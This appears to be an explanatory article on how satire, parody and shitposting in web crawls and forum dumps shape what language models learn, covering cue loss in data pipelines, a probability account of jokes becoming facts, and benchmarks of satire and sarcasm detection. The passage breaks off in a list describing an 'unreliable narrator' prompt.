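# What language models learn from satire, parody and shitposting in their training data

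## What satire and shitposting are, and how they reach a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large body of existing text. Most of that text comes from the web, where satirical newspapers publish invented stories, forum users post nonsense for fun and people say the opposite of what they mean. Human readers usually recognize that such writing isn't sincere from the name of the site, the tone or the replies. A model in training often gets the text without these cues. It might learn how to write a joke, that a certain text was a joke, or something false about the world, and each of these needs its own test.

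### Four kinds of joke text

Satire mocks a target by stating false or exaggerated things that the writer expects the reader to recognize as such. First Draft's *Understanding Information Disorder*, a guide to misleading content online, quotes a headline from the American satirical site The Babylon Bee: "CNN purchases industrial-sized washing machine to spin news before publication".

Parody imitates the form of another text or author for comic effect. *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse* (Aikin, 2012) describes LandoverBaptist.com, a site that poses as the home page of an American fundamentalist church and has run the headline "New Evidence Suggests Noah's Sons Rode Flying Dinosaurs". Satirical news is usually both satire and parody, since it mocks politicians by copying the layout and tone of a newspaper.

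Sarcasm means saying the opposite of what one means, usually to criticise. Shitposting means posting deliberately absurd, crude or low-effort material to amuse or provoke. An episode from the 2019 British election campaign involved both. Someone tweeted a mocked-up article from the Mirror, a tabloid, in which Jo Swinson, then leader of the Liberal Democrats, fired pebbles at squirrels with a slingshot. This shitpost carried the byline "Wurrance Telephene", an author Vice's *Election Irony Watch* sarcastically called "very realistically-named". Swinson later denied the story in public.

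The silly byline was a cue, meaning anything that lets a reader see that a text is a joke. Other cues include the site's name, a tag such as "/s" (internet shorthand for sarcasm), the style, and the replies.

### Poe's law

In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, a user called Nathan Poe wrote that any parody of a creationist will fool somebody unless it includes a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour. Internet users have since applied the remark to extreme views of every kind, and call it Poe's law.

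Aikin, a philosopher, separates several claims that people make under that name. The weakest is that some readers will keep mistaking parodies for sincere statements. Landover Baptist's published mail fits this claim, since most of the letter writers scold the site for getting Christianity wrong, but Aikin regards it as little more than a truism about indirect speech. A bolder claim is that every parody page has a sincere counterpart at least as extreme. This matters a good deal for language models because it implies that when a page carries no overt cue, nothing in its content can settle whether the author meant it.

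To show why people find this believable, Aikin compares the parody site with a sincere Sunday-school site that uses a verse from Genesis to argue against global warming. The essay clarifies the law but does not try to prove it. The clearest sign that Landover Baptist is a parody is a link to a shop that sells atheist T-shirts, which a reader who has only the text of an article never sees.

Survey evidence suggests that few Americans are certain that claims from news satire are true. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett took 48 claims from widely shared satirical stories, rewrote each as a plain statement and asked a panel of Americans whether it was true. On average, 7% answered "definitely true", against 9% for falsehoods from other sources. The most widely believed satirical claim reached about 16%. In another survey, about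 4% gave that answer to statements the researchers had invented, only slightly below the average for satirical claims. Panel members saw the claims without a source or picture, which is also roughly how jokes often reach a language model. Poulsen and colleagues concede that their sober rewording may have inflated belief.

Mild satire can be harder to spot than the extreme kind Poe had in mind. Nieman Lab's *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), by the same three researchers, mentions a claim that John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, had described an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans". The claim sounds plausible, but it comes from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

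### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each batch, adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token slightly better. They don't need to label the text as true, false or funny. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

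Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested how the age, sources and filtering of pretraining text affect a model, and reports that fine-tuning can reduce these effects but not eliminate them.

Retrieval happens after training. When a user asks a question, the product searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those pages. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so a joke that arrives this way has no effect on the model after the conversation ends.

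### Crawls, forum dumps and licences

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages collected since 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training mix of almost six trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. The model's developers, who publish their data, first removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist for spam and adult content. A satirical newspaper is neither spam nor adult content, so its pages go on to the later filters.

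Forum dumps are a second source. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), an earlier open collection of three trillion tokens, draws on 378 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023, obtained through the Pushshift archive. After cleaning, these yielded about 80 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* lists no separate Reddit source for pretraining, but 5.9% of the data for its "midtraining", a shorter stage that follows, consists of model-written question-and-answer items based on Reddit. Such rewriting could easily keep a post's claim but lose its tone.

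Companies can also buy access. In 2024 Google and then OpenAI made agreements with Reddit for direct use of its posts, which they can use for both training and live answers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much joke text comes in through such deals because, as Soldaini and colleagues complain, commercial developers rarely describe their data in detail.

### How cues get lost

Satire can lose the cues that mark it as a joke before a crawler collects it. Columbia Journalism Review published the observation that satire can look far more credible as a bare headline in a feed than on its own site. First Draft traces a case from the run-up to France's 2017 election, when the satirical site Le Gorafi wrote that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Partisan Facebook pages turned this into new reports, using real footage of Macron wiping his hands at a factory. A worker elsewhere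 then challenged him to shake a "dirty" hand, by which point the joke had become an ordinary news item about a real event.

Serious outlets also repeat satire as fact. *No joke* (Chopra, Kulundu and Salem, 2022) reports that The Sun published a version of a parody site's story about a Ugandan man whose farts kill mosquitoes, and that a French television presenter attributed a parody account's inventions to the energy minister. Newshub (2019), a New Zealand news site, made a subtler error with the squirrel story, correctly calling it satirical but saying that The Mirror had published it. A Mirror editor said that its website had never run such a story, according to Press Gazette's *Lib Dem leader's 'fake news' warning after false 'squirrel abuse' story* (2019). A model trained on the Newshub article would therefore be given a correct label for the story along with a false claim about who published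 it.

Extraction then turns a web page's code into plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three common tools for this step. One of them, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each as main content or boilerplate by its length, its density of links and its share of very common words. Li and colleagues did not look at satire, but a site's name, a "Satire" tag or a one-line disclaimer is short and often sits among links, and this kind of rule discards such text. First Draft describes a parody of Joe Biden's campaign site that plainly admitted to being a parody only at the foot of the page. Without its footer and pictures, that page would be much harder to recognize as parody. The choice of tool also affects which pages are kept. When Li and colleagues put all three tools' output through the same filters, 61% of the pages that survived did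 so in only one tool's version.

Removing duplicates does further damage:

- Soldaini and colleagues ran their web text through a program that deletes very common paragraphs. It removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation. A later step deleted other repeated lines, such as the byline under every article by the same author.
- *Olmo 3* cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words of English) and keeps at least one copy in the whole collection. A long disclaimer that appears on every page of a satirical site could survive on one page and vanish from the rest.
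- Where near-identical documents appear on several sites, the same pipeline keeps the most recently crawled. If a serious-looking site reposts a satirical article in full and the crawler visits it later, the repost is the version that stays.

Another rule in Dolma deletes paragraphs of web text that do not end in punctuation. Applied literally, it would remove a sarcastic paragraph that ends with the tag "/s" but keep the same paragraph without the tag.

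Forum comments lose their context in a different way. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Reddit with another site, shows that the raw files store each comment as a separate record, with its text in one field and the forum's name and the parent comment's ID in others. Anyone building a training set has to decide which of these pieces to put back together. Soldaini and colleagues tried three formats on small models: each comment by itself, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and the whole thread in one document. Single comments gave the best scores, so they used those. But their tests covered areas such as common sense and question answering, and a format could do well on them while making irony harder to follow.

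They also dropped comments with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes. This removes one-line shitposts, but also one-line replies that point out the joke. The remaining comments are long ones that other users liked, some presumably because they were funny.

Extraction leaves most of an article's style in place, and style is also a cue that the article is satire. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained one small language model on real news and another on satirical news, using articles without headlines, dates or authors. They measured how badly each model predicted the sentences of a new article and passed those scores to a simple classifier. They tested it on a mix of real news and articles from satirical sites that were absent from the training data. The classifier was right 96.8% of the time, while calling everything real would have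 scored about 90%. So a full-length satirical article still differs measurably from news after its labels are gone, which counts against the strong reading of Poe's law for this genre. The result gives much less reason to think that a lone forum comment can be recognized as satire.

### Form, recognition and belief

A model trained on the squirrel story could have learned the form of a mock tabloid article. Researchers can test this by giving a base model the opening of such an article and seeing whether it continues in the same style, or by measuring whether it predicts unseen satire better than a model that never trained on any. These tests don't show whether the model takes satirical claims as fact, since a model can write a convincing Onion story about a senator and still answer questions about that senator correctly.

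The model could also have learned that the story is a joke. This shows when it identifies an unfamiliar, unlabeled text as satire, or when someone asks about the squirrels and it replies that the article was a hoax. These abilities differ somewhat, because a model might have learned about a famous hoax from the articles that debunked it and still fail to recognize a new one.

Alternatively, the model could have learned the literal content as a belief. From here on, a model belief means a claim that the model asserts and reasons from across many differently worded questions, not only when one phrase prompts it. Completing "Jo Swinson fires pebbles at" with "squirrels" is poor evidence of belief, since the model may only be recalling a sentence. It would be better evidence if the model named Swinson when asked which British politicians have faced accusations of cruelty to animals and treated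 the accusation as true, or if it advised an animal charity against inviting her.

Such a test needs a comparison, ideally with a second model that had the same training without the joke. If that isn't possible, the test can follow the survey by Poulsen and colleagues by asking about the claim in plain words, separately from any question about satire, and also asking about invented claims that were never in circulation. If the model agrees with the invented claims just as readily, its answers reflect a general tendency to agree rather than something learned from the joke.

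### Stored, fetched or supplied

An assistant that states a joke as fact may have learned the joke in training. It may instead have retrieved it, as when Google's search summaries drew on The Onion's article about eating rocks. Or the user may have supplied it, by pasting in a satirical article or by asking a question that assumes the story is true, such as why Jo Swinson shot squirrels.

An answer can look the same in a screenshot whether its claim was stored in the model during training, fetched from the web, or supplied by the user. A stored claim should come back more than once in fresh conversations with web access off and neutral wording. A fetched claim should disappear when search is off, and the page containing it should be among those the product retrieved. A supplied claim should disappear when someone asks the same thing without the pasted text or loaded premise.

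Retrieval is especially likely to pick up satire where there is a data void, a question on which the web has little or no serious text. Hardly anyone writes seriously about how a party leader treats squirrels, so a search on the subject will mostly return the joke and reports of the joke. Training still matters at that point, because a model that has learned that The Onion is satirical can discount a page from it if the product passes on the site's name along with the text.

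## Why next-word prediction might separate jokes from facts

Pretraining penalizes a model more when it gives less probability to the actual next word, regardless of whether the text is true. If a satirical article continues with an absurd claim, the model scores best by predicting that claim. But different kinds of text continue in different ways, so a model can also reduce its penalty by identifying which kind of text it has been given.

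Suppose that half the training headlines opening with "Area" come from a satirical paper and half from a news agency. The next word is "man" in 60% of the satirical paper's headlines and 2% of the agency's. A model that didn't distinguish the sources would give "man" the average probability, 31%. Scored only on whether the next word is "man", its average penalty would be 1.23 bits on the satirical headlines and 0.56 on the agency's. A model that distinguished them would do better on both, with average penalties of 0.97 and 0.14 bits.

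The two small models that Zhang and colleagues trained, one on real news and one on satire, show about half of this pattern. On a sentence about a late Manchester United goal, the news model had an average penalty of 5.86 per word and the satire model 7.93. On a satirical sentence about a man whose job is to rake the ocean flat, the news model (6.59) and the satire model (6.48) scored nearly the same. The satire model had less than a tenth as many articles to learn from, which may partly explain this result, and absurd content is also hard to predict.

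*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model gets the lowest possible penalty when its probabilities match those of the training text, given everything that came before. When that text mixes several sources, the right probabilities depend on which source the earlier words point to. A model of any design must therefore adjust its predictions to the source to reach the minimum penalty.

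How quickly a language model can adjust its predictions to the source of a text depends on how the possible sources differ. Riechers and colleagues trained small models on filler text about either Mr. Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, or Mr. Wonka, from Roald Dahl's. The models' predictions of the name were uncertain at the first "Mr." and confident once a name had appeared. The researchers also used sequences of flips from coins with different biases, where a single flip usually rules nothing out and the evidence builds up slowly. Deadpan satire is probably closer to the coin flips because it shares its vocabulary with real news, so a few paragraphs may be enough to identify it when a headline isn't.

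The argument describes a model that has reached the minimum prediction loss, and real models only get near it. Rare distinctions also reduce the loss less. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates, in a simplified setting, how much a model's loss on the next fact falls if it knows whether the passage is true or false. The reduction is one bit if half of all passages are false and, by the same formula, about 0.29 bits if 5% are.

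### The mixture formula

Suppose someone asks a model how many rocks a person should eat. The probability of any given answer is a weighted average over the kinds of text in which the question might appear:

p(answer | question) = sum over kinds of text s of p(s | question) × p(answer | s, question)

The first term, p(s | question), is the probability that a text containing this question is of kind s. It depends on how common that kind of text is and how often it contains the question. The second term, p(answer | s, question), is how often text of that kind follows the question with this answer. The formula follows from ordinary probability theory and holds exactly for the training text. A model that predicts the text well will come close to it, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to the separate terms.

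Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two kinds of text, joking and serious, and that p(joke) is 0.05. The answer "one rock a day" has probability 0.9 in joke texts and 0.01 in serious ones, so its overall probability is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545, or about 5%. Now suppose people repost the joke without its cues, making the copies indistinguishable from serious text. Only three such reposts for every two sober pages on the question would raise the 0.01 to about 0.6. The joke answer's overall probability would then be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.615, or about 62%.

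| Situation | Weight on joke text | "One rock" in joke text | "One rock" in serious-looking text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues intact | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Reposts without cues | 5% | 90% | 60% | 62% |
| Cues intact, question sounds like a set-up | 50% | 90% | 1% | 46% |
| Cues intact, context rules out jokes | 0% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Reposts without cues, context rules out jokes | 0% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

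The last two rows matter most for what follows. When the cues are intact, most of the joke answer's 5% comes from the joke texts, so asking for a medical leaflet removes nearly all of it. After the reposts, most of the 62% comes from text that looks serious, so the same request barely reduces it. The model could still tell other jokes from serious text, but it would mostly treat this one as serious.

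### When separation should fail

When a joke loses the cues that mark it as one, a model can learn it as fact, and the joke's style affects how likely that is. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a fairly small model, on both versions. The model gave the newspaper-style version the higher probability 64% of the time against novel-style text and 61% against social media posts, where 50% would mean no preference. It also favored correct spelling. These preferences should make a model less likely to learn shitposts as fact, since they are often casual and misspelled, but more likely to do so with satirical news, which copies newspaper style.

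The preference for newspaper style reversed when Li and colleagues added more biographies that agreed with the novel-style versions nine times as often as with the newspaper-style ones. They conclude that models favor the features of text that tends to agree with the rest of the training data. If they're right, a model could learn to discount a satirical newspaper despite its formal prose, as long as something in the text identifies the paper. A later section covers experiments with source labels, which identify the source directly.

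Repeating an answer raises p(answer | serious) whenever the copies look sincere. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions in the same format, so no cue marked the wrong ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that copying the frequencies would have given. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared. When the consistent false version made up 60% of the data, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% of the data, in 90%.

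A much-copied joke resembles the consistent rule, since every repost recommends the same single rock. Removing duplicates would help with exact copies but not with retellings. The comparison is limited because Krestnikov's models were far smaller than commercial ones, and because the truth did slightly better than one false rule of a different design, for reasons that remain unclear. Still, the results give little support to the hope that training filters out falsehoods merely because they are false.

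A data void affects both terms. Suppose a question appears on 20 joke pages and one serious page. Then p(joke | question) is about 95%, even if jokes are a tiny share of the web. With the earlier figures, the joke answer gets a probability of about 86%. Google blamed such a void for its rock-eating answer, although that joke came through retrieval.

Serious text can help a model answer a question that the text doesn't directly address. Even if no serious author has ever discussed eating rocks daily, text about digestion gives a model some basis for answering "none" when asked how many to eat. It has no comparable basis for judging whether Jo Swinson fired pebbles at squirrels. By this reasoning, plausible inventions about particular people should be harder for a model to reject than absurd claims about nature.

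The remaining failure comes from the wording of the question. A plainly worded question may not indicate whether the user wants a fact or a punchline, and one that borrows the joke's phrasing makes a joke answer more probable. Ravfogel and colleagues measured a related effect in Llama-3-8B by having it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The false sentences contained no information about the person in question and only suggested that the text was of a kind where such errors are common.

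### Truthful and untruthful authors

"Kinds of text" could mean anything from a genre to a single website. One proposal is that models also sort authors by how truthful they are.

A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how a model could learn to tell types of author apart. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents by three types of author. One type accepted a set of statements A, another accepted a different set B, and the third accepted everything in both, contradictions included. He then trained a small network on the documents, none of which named its author. A simple classifier could identify the author type 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through a document. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-type documents, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

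Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, extend this idea to truth. They reason that because no source is right about everything, a model can acquire a general notion of truthfulness only by linking sources that are reliable on different topics. It could do this if such sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group of sources a truthful persona. The BBC and the New York Times might belong to a truthful persona, and the conspiracy site InfoWars to an untruthful one. Given a new text, the model infers the persona and continues the text accordingly.

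Joshi and colleagues' first evidence comes from Alpaca, a small assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They used a simple classifier to predict, from Alpaca's internal activity as it read a question, whether its answer would be truthful. The predictions were better than chance but not very good, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. The researchers think the classifier probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in the question. In the formula, this would correspond to p(s | question).

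They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others with no factual connection to them. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut the share to 10%, while training on ordinary question-and-answer data brought no improvement. We would expect a change to spread across unrelated topics like this if training had switched the model from one persona to another. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise, so a model can improve its score by much just by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters found that truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though the model trained on untruthful answers still fell to 31%.

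The cleanest test used invented arithmetic. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, and each equation began with the name of the "agent" that had produced it. In one dataset, some agents were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. A model trained on it extended an agent's habits to an operator it had never seen that agent use. In another dataset, the fully trained agents were each right about a different pair of operators, so there was no truthful group to learn from. The model trained on it generalized erratically and even gave wrong answers for the most truthful agent. Correct answers alone don't seem to be enough for a model to generalize truthfully unless something connects the agents that give them.

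Joshi and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity contained both the correct and the incorrect answer to an equation, whichever kind of agent it was imitating. They infer that the model computes both and then selects one. If larger models do the same with jokes, they could store "one rock a day" alongside the sensible answer, and fine-tuning would only need to change which one they select. However, the toy setup makes this easy because it explicitly names the agent and the two answers are about equally hard to compute.

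Satire doesn't fit neatly into this account. Joshi and colleagues define untruthful text as plausible misinformation that could mislead people, and they did not test satire. The Onion makes false claims, as InfoWars does, but it is written in the style of the BBC and usually gets a senator's party and state right. A model might group it with either outlet or give it a category of its own. Only in the last case would the model have learned, as human readers have, that The Onion is joking.

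Ravfogel and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on style. If false statements tend to appear together, a model can predict text better by keeping track of truth, even when true and false passages look alike. Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is thin. In a collection of news articles, two events labeled false appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance, but the label means only that the article presents the event as not having happened, which can be accurate reporting.

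In training experiments, small models first memorized the facts, within about 1,000 batches of data, and went on predicting the true fact even in false passages. They started to distinguish true passages from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. When every training example was true, the distinction never appeared. This raises the possibility that a model needs some exposure to false text to learn to set it apart. Another experiment used steering, which means shifting a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it runs. In Llama-3-8B, shifting the activity from "false" towards "true" made correct answers more likely, even after misleading sentences.

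### Whether a text-trained model has beliefs

If a model can imitate The Onion and a geologist equally well, it isn't obvious which imitation, if either, expresses what the model believes. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors who disagree need not have its own belief about a claim, and that only the authors it imitates have such beliefs.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Belief has truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while imagining has no such standard. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to match text, and a state that helps predict a satirical article serves that purpose even if it represents something false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only general pretraining don't have beliefs, even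 if they represent the world in detail. Models that developers later fine-tune for truthfulness might, because representing the truth then becomes part of their states' purpose. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true.

Other accounts of belief are less demanding. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that view, an assistant that aims to give healthy advice and believes that eating rocks is healthy would tend to put rocks in its meal plans. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs under almost all the theories it surveys. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) deliberately uses an undemanding definition of belief, partly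 because stricter ones would rule out many beliefs that people hold.

The behavioral definition of model belief introduced earlier belongs with these undemanding accounts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether that sort of definition describes anything real in models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the number ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. Smolin and Wilder add that a skeptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

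That concession matters little for questions about satire. Whether a joke has changed a model's statements and recommendations is a question about behavior, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the model's states count as beliefs in Hofweber and colleagues' sense. However, a behavioral definition can't show that a model is sincere, and it fails if the model conceals what it would otherwise say.

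A model's probabilities also need careful interpretation. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's confidence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of yes-type answers by the combined probability of yes-type and no-type answers. If a model gives 6% to "yes", 54% to "no" and the rest to evasions, its confidence is 10%. In a person, 10% would suggest mild doubt that the claim is false. In a base model, it could just as well mean that about a tenth of the texts that raise the question are jokes. One way to tell is to ask again in a setting that plainly calls for a serious answer, such as a draft of a hospital's dietary advice. If the figure drops to almost nothing, the model has kept the joke separate from serious text, but if it stays the same, the model has mixed the two.

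## Tests of whether models can recognise, explain and write satire

The most direct way to test whether a model can tell jokes from serious text is to show it some text and ask. In other tests, the model has to explain a joke or write one. Current models do very well on some tests and barely beat guessing on others, partly because the tests differ in how much text the model is given and how the question is posed.

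### How a detection test works

Researchers have a model sort texts that people have already labelled as satire or ordinary writing, without showing it the labels. If satire is the positive class (the one the test looks for), the false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that the model calls satire, and the false negative rate is the share of satirical texts that it calls ordinary. A test that treats ordinary writing as the positive class swaps the two rates, so comparing results requires knowing which class each test treats as positive.

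Accuracy, the share of texts that the model labels correctly, can hide both kinds of error. If 50 of 1,000 articles are satirical, a program that labels every article as ordinary news is 95% accurate but misses all 50 satirical ones.

A detector can also have a high catch rate because it labels too many texts as humorous. Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023), in *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, fine-tuned a small language model called RoBERTa separately on nine collections of jokes and serious texts, and on a mixture of several. One of the detectors labelled practically every headline from The Onion as humorous, but it did the same with practically every exchange from Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop* and the zombie series *The Walking Dead*. The jokes in its training collection averaged 27 words and the serious texts, which were news articles, averaged 779, so it may simply have learned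 to label short texts as jokes.

Nearly all the detectors had an F1 score above 0.9 on unseen texts from their own collection, but many did much worse on the others. One trained on puns scored 0.98 on puns but averaged only 0.27 across all the collections, and it detected 1% of the Onion headlines. The detector trained on the mixture had the best average, 0.80, and Baranov and colleagues conclude that variety in the training jokes matters more than their number. They also tested the early 2023 version of ChatGPT without extra training, and it averaged 0.73 and detected 59% of the Onion headlines.

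### Single sentences from Romanian news

Some of the most detailed error rates for recent models come from work on Romanian. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) starts with 13,873 sentences that people had labeled one by one, taken from satirical and ordinary news sites. Tags replace the names of people, places and organizations, so that a model can't rely on recognizing a satirist's favorite targets. The researchers then made more than 600,000 code-mixed versions, in which part of the sentence switches to English, German, French or Italian. Their methods ranged from translating random words to having a language model rewrite the sentence.

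The table gives results on the code-mixed test sentences. A false positive is an ordinary sentence that the model classified as satire. "Prompted" models received only instructions, while "fine-tuned" models were first trained on labeled examples.

| Model | Set-up | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 92.0% | 1.2% | about 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Fine-tuned | 26.1% | 21.5% | 75.7% |
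| GPT-4.1 mini | Prompted | 64.5% | 11.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted | 27.8% | 32.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Prompted | 48.5% | 10.1% | 67.1% |

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, missed almost no satire because it labelled almost every sentence satirical. The error rates and accuracies together imply that about 40% of the test sentences were satirical, which explains the model's 45% accuracy in the table. A program that always answered "ordinary" would have been right about 60% of the time.

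GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna, both from OpenAI, have similar accuracy, but GPT-5 mini misses more satire and GPT-6 Luna mistakes more ordinary news for satire. This difference would matter when searching for satire in a web crawl, where it is much rarer than in this test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences are satirical and the error rates stay the same. GPT-6 Luna would flag 90 of the satirical sentences and about 4,800 ordinary ones, while GPT-5 mini would flag 67 and about 2,750. In both cases, about 98% of the flagged sentences would be ordinary news.

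Most of the prompted models often label non-satirical text as satire. The instructions may contribute, since they introduce the model as an expert in detecting satire and irony. The models also seem to mistake strangeness for humor. When the researchers translated random words, which often produced unnatural sentences, Gemma 3 27B's false positive rate rose from 76.3% on the original Romanian to 97.9%. GPT-5 mini's rate hardly changed, although it missed more satire.

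Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved some models' accuracy and reduced others'. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the original Romanian rose from 63.4% to 68.0%. The accuracy of RoLlama, a small model adapted to Romanian, fell from 61.0% to 51.9%, mostly because it labelled more non-satirical sentences as satirical. For example, it labelled a sentence about the many possible uses of a "revolutionary invention" as satirical, reasoning that satire is often optimistic.

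Fine-tuning cut Gemma 3 27B's false positive rate by more than two-thirds but made it miss more satire. The model may already have detected some relevant differences between the sentences but set its threshold for satire too low. However, fine-tuning can also teach a detector to rely on features of particular websites. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by McHardy, Adel and Klinger in which satire detectors relied on superficial features of the source. Removing names eliminates only some of these features.

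The researchers tested several of OpenAI's larger models on a smaller set of 391 code-mixed sentences that human annotators had approved. GPT-5 was right 61.2% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 60.1%, GPT-6 Astra 59.4% and GPT-6 Sol 56.7%. Always giving the more common label would have scored 55.8%. Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, reached 73.9% after fine-tuning.

These are poor results for such capable models, but the test is narrow. The 391 items are all variants of 50 original sentences, and one class comes entirely from 13 of them, so a few misjudged sentences could shift the scores considerably. A single sentence may also contain too little information to classify. One satirical example consists of a name tag and the word "contemplative", and a human reader would also need the rest of the article to recognise it as satire.

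### Sarcasm and puns

Missing context also makes sarcasm harder to detect. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025), which treats sarcasm as a type of irony, used six collections of tweets, forum arguments and Reddit comments. On the two tweet collections, RoBERTa detectors scored 0.78 and 0.70 when trained and tested on the same collection, but 0.43 and 0.55 when trained on one and tested on the other. Detectors trained and tested on Reddit comments scored only about 0.60 to 0.65.

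Part of the difficulty is deciding on the right answer. In one of the tweet collections, people said whether their own tweets were sarcastic and what they had meant. One person wrote, "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen," as a request for a cup of tea. When asked for the intended meaning, GPT-3.5 replied that the husband seemed to have trouble locating the kitchen. In other cases, a human evaluator agreed with the model rather than the official label, so some of a detector's recorded errors are disagreements about how to read the joke.

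The wording of the question made a large difference. When Yi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only whether a text contained irony, it averaged 0.45 across the six collections. They then gave it three prompts that variously described irony, set out steps for finding it and asked for a probability, and took a majority vote. The average rose to 0.71, close to the 0.73 or 0.74 of detectors fine-tuned on each collection. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. But the improvement required no further training, which shows that testing a model with a plain question can greatly underestimate its ability.

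Puns are a more self-contained test, since the double meaning is in the sentence. Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025) took the pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", and replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", keeping the sentence's structure but removing its second meaning. Changes like this caused large drops in the models' accuracy. On unfamiliar puns, their accuracy in distinguishing puns from other sentences fell as low as 20%, when guessing would give 50%.

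A score that far below chance can't come from random guessing. The models were following a cue that pointed the wrong way, probably the familiar shape of the sentence. The research team calls their understanding of puns an illusion, which may go too far. Someone who knows the original could find the wyvern funny precisely because it ruins the pun, and yet correctly say that no pun remains. Still, the result is what one would expect from models that had learned the form of a pun better than the way it works. (A later section covers tests that use absurd questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum.)

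### Explaining the joke

Explaining satire is harder to do by matching surface patterns, because the model has to say what a piece mocks. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested models on 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, its Australian counterpart. They told the models that the articles were satire and asked them to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind each one and explain the satire. The models could search the web first.

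Four small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, were tested on both sets. Two of OpenAI's larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, were tested on 100 Betoota articles. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for the target and one for the explanation.

The researchers compared a plain request with a prompt based on the unreliable narrator, a literary term for a narrator whose account the reader shouldn't take at face value. The prompt explained that satirical news has such a narrator, a reporter who describes absurd events with a straight face. It asked the model to do four things:

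1. Choose the type of narrator from a list of four, such as the "naif", who fails to notice that anything is wrong.
2. State what the narrator presents on the surface.
3. State what the author behind the narrator really believes.
4. Explain how the gap between the two creates the satire.

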